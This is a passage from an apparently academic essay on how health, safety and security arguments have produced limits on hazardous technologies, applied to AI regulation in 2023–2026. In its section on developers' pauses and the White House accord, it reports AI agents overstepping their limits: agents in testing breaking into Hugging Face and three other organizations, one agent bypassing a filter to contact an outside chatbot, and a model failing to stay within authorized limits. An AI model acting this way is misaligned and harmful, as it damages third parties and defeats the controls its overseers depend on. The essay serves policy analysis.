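| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931, hardly enforced | 1969, then the 1980s | Ban adopted 1998 |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1924–25 | 1924–25, local and temporary | 1970s | Banned in road vehicles 1996 |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978, aerosols | 1987 | Phase-out agreed 1990–92 |

The delay between the warning and serious control was at least 70 years for asbestos, about 50 for leaded petrol and 13 for CFCs. The warnings all concerned health, so framing cannot explain the difference. The kind of evidence available explains some of it. Gee and Greenberg point out that asbestos diseases appear ten to forty years after exposure. Whenever researchers proved that past conditions had been deadly, companies could reply that factories had since become cleaner, and nobody could disprove this for another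 generation. Chemists predicted ozone loss from reactions they could study in a laboratory, and satellites and ground stations could then measure the loss.

Commercial interests explain more. Substitutes for most uses of asbestos existed by the 1970s, but asbestos was cheap because workers, their families and health services bore much of its cost, and industry cartels kept the alternatives from spreading. This qualifies the view that restraint follows once a substitute appears, because somebody still had to make asbestos more expensive or illegal.

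Presentation sometimes mattered within the health framing. In 1982 British television showed a two-hour documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who was dying of cancer caused by asbestos she had been exposed to long before, during a few months' work in a factory. Richard Doll, who had established the link between asbestos and lung cancer in 1955, criticized the programme as unscientific and emotional. The government responded by carrying out recommendations that an official inquiry had made three years earlier and by lowering the permitted dust levels. Jefferson's story apparently moved ministers when the statistics already available had not, although unions and victims' families had been pressing them too.

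Progress against leaded petrol began for a partly technical reason. American regulators first required filling stations to offer unleaded fuel because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean other pollutants from exhaust. They then cut the lead content of ordinary petrol on health grounds. The manufacturers sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm. The next year, Congress wrote similar precautionary language into several parts of the Clean Air Act, including the section on ozone. The long failure to control lead therefore helped produce the law that allowed quicker action on CFCs.

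Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that the Netherlands would have avoided some 34,000 cases of asbestos disease if it had banned the material in 1965 instead of 1993. A defender of security framing could reasonably say that health arguments that take 70 years to work are useless against a catastrophe that must be prevented the first time.

However, *Late lessons* cannot show how often health warnings fail, because its editors looked for warnings that governments had neglected. Securitization scholars similarly looked for claims that audiences had accepted. Still, according to PreventionWeb, five stories in the second volume, published in 2013, show the benefits of responding quickly.

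### Alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution say that governments regularly act on health warnings and later find that nothing was wrong, which would make such warnings a poor guide. The editors of the first volume asked industry representatives for examples but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature and interviewed experts, and in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* they collected 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation.

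A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had taken measures against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the activity did not pose it. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions. In about a third of the 88, the evidence indicated a real risk, and in another third, scientists still disagreed or lacked data. The rest included scares that governments had never acted on, such as the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism.

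The four cases were a 1971 American decision to plant extra maize against a crop disease that did not return, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a vaccination programme against swine flu. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved limits on a product or technique, and saccharin stayed on sale. In the other two cases, the government increased planting or vaccination because it feared a natural danger.

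The 88 cases are accusations, not a sample of regulations, so the result does not mean that 4 in 88 precautionary measures are mistaken. The second condition is also hard to meet, because scientists can rarely show with high confidence that something is harmless. A needless rule may therefore stay in the undecided group for a long time. A critic of regulation would probably have used a less strict condition. Still, critics had every reason to put forward their best examples, and about a third of those turned out to involve real risks.

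The swine flu programme also shows how fast a government can act on a health argument. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and one died. Within about two months President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the programme stopped. The epidemic never came, and the vaccinations led to some deaths.

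This response did not require anyone to name an enemy. Officials remembered 1918, knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic, and had a remedy ready. Haste in a health emergency can evidently cut short debate too, which is the drawback Wæver associated with security. One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. According to the minutes, the committee never properly discussed the idea, and some people later blamed the eagerness of the official in charge of disease control.

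### Security appeals that failed

Appeals to survival have also failed at times. Baruch's speech in 1946 produced no agreement on atomic energy, and Russia vetoed the attempt to make climate change a regular concern of the Security Council. The climate warnings of the 1980s are a more instructive case, because their form changed while the central forecast stayed the same.

In 1979 an American scientific panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. According to Allan, this range was unchanged in 1988. At the Toronto conference that year, which compared the danger to nuclear war, scientists stressed how uncertain and possibly catastrophic the future was. Governments then set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science, and negotiated the UN climate treaty of 1992. Most explanations of how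 climate reached the international agenda say that scientists reduced the uncertainty, but Allan found almost the reverse in the texts he studied.

Allan concludes that the security language put climate on the agenda but failed to bring about strong international action. The first claim is plausible but not certain, because other factors may have contributed. The United States had a severe drought and heatwave in the summer of 1988, the ozone treaty had just shown that governments could agree on the atmosphere, and, as Allan acknowledges, the conference also made specific proposals, including cuts in emissions. The second claim is harder to dispute, since climate received much weaker limits than ozone despite much stronger security language than ozone had before 1987.

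The difference in cost described by Sunstein would explain the weak limits even if framing had no effect, so the comparison does not show that security language did harm. It shows that an appeal to survival from respected scientists was not enough to make governments accept a limit they considered expensive. It also suggests that attention and restraint need separate explanations, since a framing can put an issue on the agenda without leading to restraint.

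The few scholars who have studied failures disagree about their causes. One study that Ruzicka discusses concerns the *Elektron*, a Russian trawler that fled Norwegian waters in 2005 with two Norwegian inspectors on board. Some people tried to present the incident as a security matter, with little success, and the researchers attributed this to the speakers' lack of standing. Ruzicka doubts that this explains failures in general, because prominent speakers fail too. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the two governments did not treat it as a matter of survival, though one might have expected them to.

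To estimate fairly how often each framing works, researchers would need a list of warnings chosen without regard to their outcome. For each warning, they would have to use documents from before the decision to classify how advocates framed the danger, and record what restraint would have meant giving up. No existing collection does all of this. For now, historical cases can refute the claims that security framing is always needed and that it is always enough, but they cannot show which framing is more likely to work.

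### Experiments on climate messages

Experiments solve the problem of comparison by randomly assigning people to read different messages. The groups should then be alike in other respects, so a difference in their answers is probably due to the message. Ruzicka notes that securitization theory had ruled out experiments from the start, although Stéphane Baele and Catarina Thomson proposed a programme of them in 2017. Researchers on climate communication had already begun running experiments by then.

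The study closest to the question is *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* by Myers, Nisbet, Maibach and colleagues (2012). In December 2010 they surveyed 1,127 people chosen to represent the American population. Each person read one of three news articles about climate change. Each article stressed the risks to the environment, public health or national security, along with the benefits of action. The researchers had already sorted the participants into six groups, from those most alarmed about climate change to those who dismissed it.

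Across the groups, the health article was the most likely to arouse emotions that go with support for action, especially hope. The national security article may have backfired among people who doubted or dismissed climate change, because it tended to make them angry. Campaigners often choose the national security argument to reach these people, assuming that conservatives trust the armed forces. The experiment does not support that assumption, but it measured only what readers felt after one article, not whether they would back a law.

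Later work that asked about policy found less effect from framing. In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath reported two experiments with 1,675 people in all. They compared the usual justification for cutting emissions, that it reduces the risks of climate change, with arguments about jobs and technology, stronger communities, and better health. None of the alternatives reliably increased support, and they suggested that campaigners might as well keep to the usual justification.

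Dasandi, Graham, Hudson and colleagues (2022) found more encouraging results for health framing. They tested combinations of messages on 7,500 people in China, Germany, India, Britain and the United States, and their title gives the main result: *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support for climate policies*. They did not directly test an appeal to national security. Their work is still relevant to the choice between appealing to the nation and appealing to humanity, because global messages did well even in countries that compete with one another.

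The largest test shows that such effects are usually small. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it seem closer in time and place | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6% |
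| Willingness to share information | Frightening or gloomy messages | +12.1% |
| Effort on a task that paid for tree planting | None | No increase |

Gloomy messages, the intervention closest to an appeal to survival, had by far the largest effect on what people were willing to share. No intervention got people to do more of the tedious task that paid for trees, and several made them do less. Allan found a similar pattern in the 1980s, when alarm brought attention more readily than action that required sacrifice. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the experiment used brief messages about climate and no threat of attack.

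### Experiments on AI

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested comparable messages about AI in three experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). People read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made readers more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms such as biased decisions. People in every group worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

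This answers a common objection to humanity security framing, that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems people already have. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and the Cold War surveys on nuclear war showed that concern need not become a political priority.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested rivalry with China more directly in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). In June 2018 they told 2,000 American adults that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some read nothing more, while others read one of three short articles. The first said that the United States must invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a national security official. The second warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted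 the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two policies: investing more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and cooperating with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The articles changed support for either policy very little, though people who had read Musk's warning favoured cooperation over investment, while the other groups supported the two about equally. The appeal to common humanity did no better than Musk's warning, but this comparison is uncertain because the speakers differed, and readers may have been responding to Musk or Hawking instead of the argument.

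Answers to the two questions were also almost unrelated. Many people wanted the United States both to arm and to cooperate, even though each question mentioned the sacrifice involved. Governments can also put off choosing between the two for a while, but a binding limit eventually forces them to choose. The survey dates from 2018, when most respondents had never used a system that could hold a conversation. People with firmer opinions today might react differently.

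### From survey answers to legislation

An experiment of this kind measures only how people react to the wording of a news article a minute after reading it alone, which is one step in a long process. The campaign against fallout lasted nine years, from Castle Bravo to the treaty, and repetition by doctors, mothers' groups and presidential candidates may have had effects that a single article could not.

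Real campaigns also meet opposition. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people opposing arguments about an issue and found that equally strong ones tended to cancel out. A message that works alone in an experiment may therefore have no lasting effect in a debate like the one over the Chemical Weapons Convention, where both sides appealed to national security.

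A real change in public opinion may not change a law. Most Americans supported a test ban six years before the treaty. A message that raises national support by two or three points, mostly among people whose senators already agree, wins no votes in the Senate. A smaller change in the states of doubtful senators could matter more. The anger that Myers and colleagues found among sceptical readers matters because those readers elect some of the legislators whose votes a treaty needs.

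Policymakers may also respond to different arguments from the public. The risk of skin cancer persuaded American shoppers, but the Council of Economic Advisers wanted a comparison of costs and benefits, and the senators who doubted the test ban wanted to hear from generals. Experiments on politicians are rare because few agree to take part. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer, Loewen, Soroka and colleagues tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that their willingness to take risks changed when the researchers described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. It is therefore plausible that framing can influence lawmakers, but the experiment did not compare health arguments with security ones, and its participants had no ministries, companies or foreign rivals pressing them to choose otherwise.

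## Which arguments have produced limits on AI so far

Governments have adopted enough measures on AI since 2023 to give some idea of which arguments lead to limits outside experiments. The table sorts the main measures by the argument that dominates their text and their sponsors' statements. A limit on development restricts which systems a company may build or train. A limit on use restricts what a finished system may do, or what people may do with it. A disclosure rule requires a company to reveal its risks and precautions.

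| Measure | Main argument | Binding? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Product safety, health and rights | Yes | Disclosure, plus a duty to reduce the gravest risks |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Public safety | Yes | Disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Public safety | Yes | Disclosure and audits |
| State laws on companion chatbots | Protection of children | Yes | Limits use |
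| EU ban on AI-made intimate imagery | Privacy and protection of children | Yes | Limits use |
| Joe Biden's executive order of 2023 | Public safety and national security | Until January 2025 | Disclosure to the government |
| American export controls on chips | National security | Yes | Limits development in China |
| Renamed British and American AI institutes | Security and, in the United States, innovation | No | Voluntary testing |
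| White House accord of 2026 | Customer trust and American leadership | No | Company controls and audits |
| US–China dialogue of 2026 | Shared risks | No | Talks |
| Developers' pauses of 2026 | Loss of control over their own systems | No | Limits development for a time |

None of these measures puts a binding limit on which AI systems an American company may develop at home.

### Public safety and product safety

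The European Union's AI Act of 2024 works much like a law on the safety of machinery or toys. Its aims, stated in Article 1, are a working single market and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Its drafters therefore could hardly have based it on a national security argument.

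The EU's AI Act also covers catastrophic risk. Since August 2025 it has applied to general-purpose models, the large systems that can do many kinds of task and are used to run chatbots. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, rights or society as a whole. The act's explanatory passages mention chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and unintended problems of control. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and require it to withdraw a model from the European market.

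California took two attempts to pass a law on the same dangers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties, and required them to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should write the rules because AI mattered so much to American competitiveness and national security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

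Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most capable models will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

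SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce these risks, with penalties of up to $1 million for breaking their own published rules. They must also report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which handles earthquakes and wildfires. The law does not stop them from training or releasing a model. Its threshold of 50 deaths is about the toll of a small airliner crash, so it treats even catastrophic AI risk as a public safety problem rather than a threat to human survival. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had recommended more transparency, drawing on the history of tobacco and oil companies that hid evidence of harm.

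California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed in 2025, come close to a natural experiment. They had the same sponsor and dealt with much the same danger. SB 1047 called it "critical harm" and SB 53 called it "catastrophic risk", which is, if anything, more alarming. The main difference was what the bills demanded of companies. Several large developers already published safety policies of the kind SB 53 required, and Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, endorsed it. This supports the view that what a limit demands of companies matters more than its framing, although Newsom also had another year's evidence about what AI models could do when he signed SB 53.

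New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments removed the ban. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours.

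*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, attributes the wave of state laws partly to the growing power of the models and recent hacking by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two by requiring safety audits, and in October 2026 California created a process for validating AI auditors. Audits give the public more to rely on than a company's own claims, but they do not by themselves stop the company from building or releasing anything.

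### Children, intimate images and data centres

Legislators have been more willing to forbid particular uses of AI when the victims are easy to identify. In 2025 California passed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, those that talk to users as a friend or partner would. Its sponsor, state senator Steve Padilla, campaigned with the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after long conversations with one. The law requires operators to have a procedure to keep their chatbots from encouraging suicide. For users they know are minors, operators must also provide reminders at least every three hours that the chatbot is a machine, and take steps to keep it from showing them sexual images. New York has similar requirements for suicide prevention and reminders.

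The EU's ban on AI-made intimate imagery is more telling, because it came in a package that mostly loosened the AI Act. The package postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, starting on 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Users of the chatbot Grok had recently produced sexualized pictures of real women, and of some children, on a large scale.

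The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made by AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Donald Trump, who opposes most regulation of AI, signed it. It met little resistance partly because few companies depend on the banned uses for their income. A developer could obey laws like this one and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

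Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House, tried to cover both kinds of danger in one bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors might use, a child protection plan. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate despite its child protection plan. Voters do not seem to have held the attempt against Fiefia, who in June won 69.5 per cent of the vote in a primary against a sitting state senator.

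Concern about electricity, water and local surroundings has had a more physical effect on AI, through limits on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict them in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The measures limit something AI companies need, and their supporters won them mostly without warning of catastrophe.

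Limits on new data centres may do little about catastrophic risk. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, oppose a national ban on new data centres for that reason. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, they argue that companies would respond by improving their algorithms, using the computers they already have or building abroad. They cite an estimate that training a model equal to GPT-2 now costs about $73, compared with perhaps $43,000 when OpenAI developed it. They also call such a ban unilateral disarmament, since China could carry on. They want an international prohibition on superintelligence, with inspections and penalties, that would take effect only once enough countries had joined.

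### Rules made in the name of national security

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained the largest models and to share the results of safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells included the order in their study of 25 official, scientific and press texts about AI. They classed its language as mainly risk-based because their most frequent codes for it were "risk" (42 per cent) and "regulation" (20 per cent), though the order also named national security as something to protect.

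Because Biden imposed these duties under a defence law, without a vote in Congress, Trump was able to remove them without one on 20 January 2025. Only legislators can repeal the state laws, though a court or a federal law could override them.

Export controls have lasted longer. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep the chips from helping China's armed forces. The rules bind American companies but are meant to slow AI development in China. The government has also loosened them under commercial pressure. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the following May the administration had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for sale to Chinese buyers,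 although none had shipped.

Security concerns can also change policy quickly. On 29 October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials regarded a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive as a Chinese intelligence asset. Eighteen days later the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. These controls may slow a rival, but they do not make any American system safer, and no proposal to limit American developers has had comparable support from the leaders of both parties.

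In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, which test new models for dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security". The new American name includes neither "safety" nor "security", though the centre still studies cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

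Neither institute gained the power to stop a release when its name changed. Both depend on the cooperation of the companies whose models they test. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, apparently in response to the models' hacking abilities. Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, but Semafor's *white house silent on public release of its ai framework* reported that companies had not seen the details on the day of their briefing.

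### The developers' pauses

Developers imposed the only direct limits on building advanced AI in 2026. The largest pauses followed cyber incidents. In July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

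Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September, stopping nearly all training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced the pause to an agent that bypassed a filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

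Companies have also delayed products when no known break-in was the immediate cause. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

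In these explanations, "security" mostly means protecting computers from intrusion, which is an engineering problem. The companies said that their systems had gone beyond their permissions and that they needed better controls. Such statements are closer to a manufacturer's recall of a faulty product than to a government's declaration of a threat to survival, though some executives also warn of much worse to come.

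Competition had already weakened the companies' promises to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to coordinate the speed of development and on countries to cooperate. Private plaintiffs have since sued the companies under antitrust law, alleging that they coordinated to "pace" AI development. A law requiring everyone to slow down would remove both the antitrust risk and the fear that a competitor might carry on.

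### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board of directors. The controls are to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.

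The accord therefore covers some catastrophic risks, but its stated reasons are commercial and civic. The text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". According to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), Amodei described the accord as a way "to win safely", a phrase that combines the safety argument with the one about competition.

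National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The accord also does not specify what an auditor must test. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the companies could "define what counts as safety". The signatories said only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Biden had also obtained voluntary commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023.

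On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should also have met by then. The deadlines make failures easier to see, but the accord sets no penalty for missing them.

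Trump had meanwhile set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to recommend policies. Clayton has argued more like a consumer regulator, though the choice of an intelligence chief suggests a security framing. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The task force is considering whether developers should have to report incidents. Over the summer, Anthropic's agents had, among other things, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Clayton also said he did not want to hold companies back. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's report will cover both the dangers of AI and the possible harm from excessive regulation.

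### Talks with China

In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on safety so that AI would always stay under human control. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

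The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the presidents had agreed on one rule, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He called the agreement a major achievement of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The rule seems to extend a November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would also create joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

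If both governments keep to it, the rule limits how armed forces use AI, but not what companies develop. Bessent said that it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) records that China's ministries had just objected to the new American rule on renting chips. So within one week in November, fear of a rival led to a binding regulation, while concern about a shared danger led to a promise, and neither government has described a way to check compliance with it.

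### Legal powers and framing

Governments choose their arguments partly to fit their legal powers, so this contrast does not prove that humanity security framing is weak or that public safety arguments are strong. California and Illinois have wide authority over public safety but no foreign policy or army. The EU can regulate products but not its members' national security. An American official who wants to restrict chip sales has to use export laws that call for a national security reason. Some arguments would therefore match the measures they support even if framing persuaded nobody.

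The pattern shows that legislators can pass binding laws on catastrophic risks from AI without first accepting that AI threatens the nation's survival, since those in several democracies have done so. Talk of extinction may still have helped bring the subject to their attention, as hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a public warning in 2023. But the laws mainly require companies to assess and disclose dangers, and the California and New York bills became law only after they no longer barred dangerous releases.

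Opponents of regulation have also invoked security, as OpenAI did in 2024 against California's first bill. But in July 2025, concern for identifiable people at home outweighed appeals to the race with China, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had abandoned a compromise on the ban because she worried about its effect on laws that protect children and musicians.

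In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Industry groups also make an economic case for overriding state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that doing so would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

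Leahy and Alfour use national security to argue for strict limits on American AI companies rather than against them. They say that American developers have weakened national security by publishing research, protecting their models badly and letting adversaries use them, and that superintelligence would be an "enemy from within". So far Congress has not enacted any such limit.

### Federal bills after the midterm elections

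The FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, combines public safety rules with an emergency power. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to assess risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This would be the first direct power in American law to stop a company from developing a dangerous model. It is the part of the bill closest to a security framing, because it gives an official exceptional authority to respond to a grave threat.

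The dispute over the bill has been mostly about how far it should limit state regulation. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. An earlier draft had included a three-year freeze on state laws, which 203 state legislators opposed in a joint letter. Trahan now proposes a federal minimum that would let stricter state laws stand. Her new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for companies that use AI to build more capable AI. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

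Other members of Congress want firmer limits. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency could protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, much as SB 1047 would have, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.

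Democrats won both houses in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. A binding limit on American developers would therefore need either many Republican votes or the signature of a president who has rejected regulating AI before harm occurs.

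## Whether AI resembles CFCs or weapons in the ways that matter

No democracy has yet set a lasting limit on how capable an AI system its companies may build, so any account of what would persuade one to has to draw on older technologies. Those comparisons are only as reliable as AI's resemblance to the older technologies. Six features mattered most in the older cases.

| Feature | CFCs, 1987 | Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | Chemical weapons, 1993 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
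|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm people can picture | Skin cancer | Cancer in children | Gas attacks, leaks near depots | Harm to children and fake images, but hardly loss of control |
| Substitute | For some uses, with more expected | Underground tests | Other weapons | Specialized systems for some tasks |
| Producers | A few large companies | Three governments, with France and China outside the treaty | Potentially any country with a chemical industry | A few developers and chip makers, but models are easy to copy |
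| Military value | Slight | High, but underground tests kept most of it | Low for the United States | Governments expect it to be very high |
| Rivalry between states | Commercial | Intense, but easing after Cuba | Easing after the Cold War | Intense |
| Verification | Fairly easy | Easy without inspectors | Hard, needs inspectors | Feasible for large data centres, very hard for research and copies |

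The features affect different parts of the inequality *B* > *C* + *pL*. A harm that voters can picture raises *B*, the benefit they see in a limit. Substitutes lower *C*, what a country gives up by accepting the limit, while military value raises it. Having few producers and easy verification lowers *p*, the chance of cheating, and rivalry raises *L*, the harm that cheating does. Counting the features that AI shares with CFCs or weapons in the table therefore proves little, because one very large term can outweigh the others.

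### Harm and substitutes

People knew what skin cancer was, and parents in the 1950s could imagine strontium-90 in a glass of milk. People today can also picture a chatbot encouraging a teenager to kill himself, which helps explain why legislators have acted on chatbots. A system that escapes human control is much harder to imagine. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites several scholars who contrast the disagreement about AI's dangers with the united reaction to Hiroshima. OpenAI's agents gave the public a real example of escape from human control in July 2026, but they attacked a company, and the attack did not affect most people's lives.

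Limiting CFCs to prevent skin cancer, the harm people pictured, also protected crops and sea life, because the wider damage scientists feared had the same cause. AI is closer to nuclear testing in this respect. A law can protect children from chatbots without restricting the most dangerous models, much as the 1963 test ban treaty ended most fallout but let countries keep developing weapons through underground tests.

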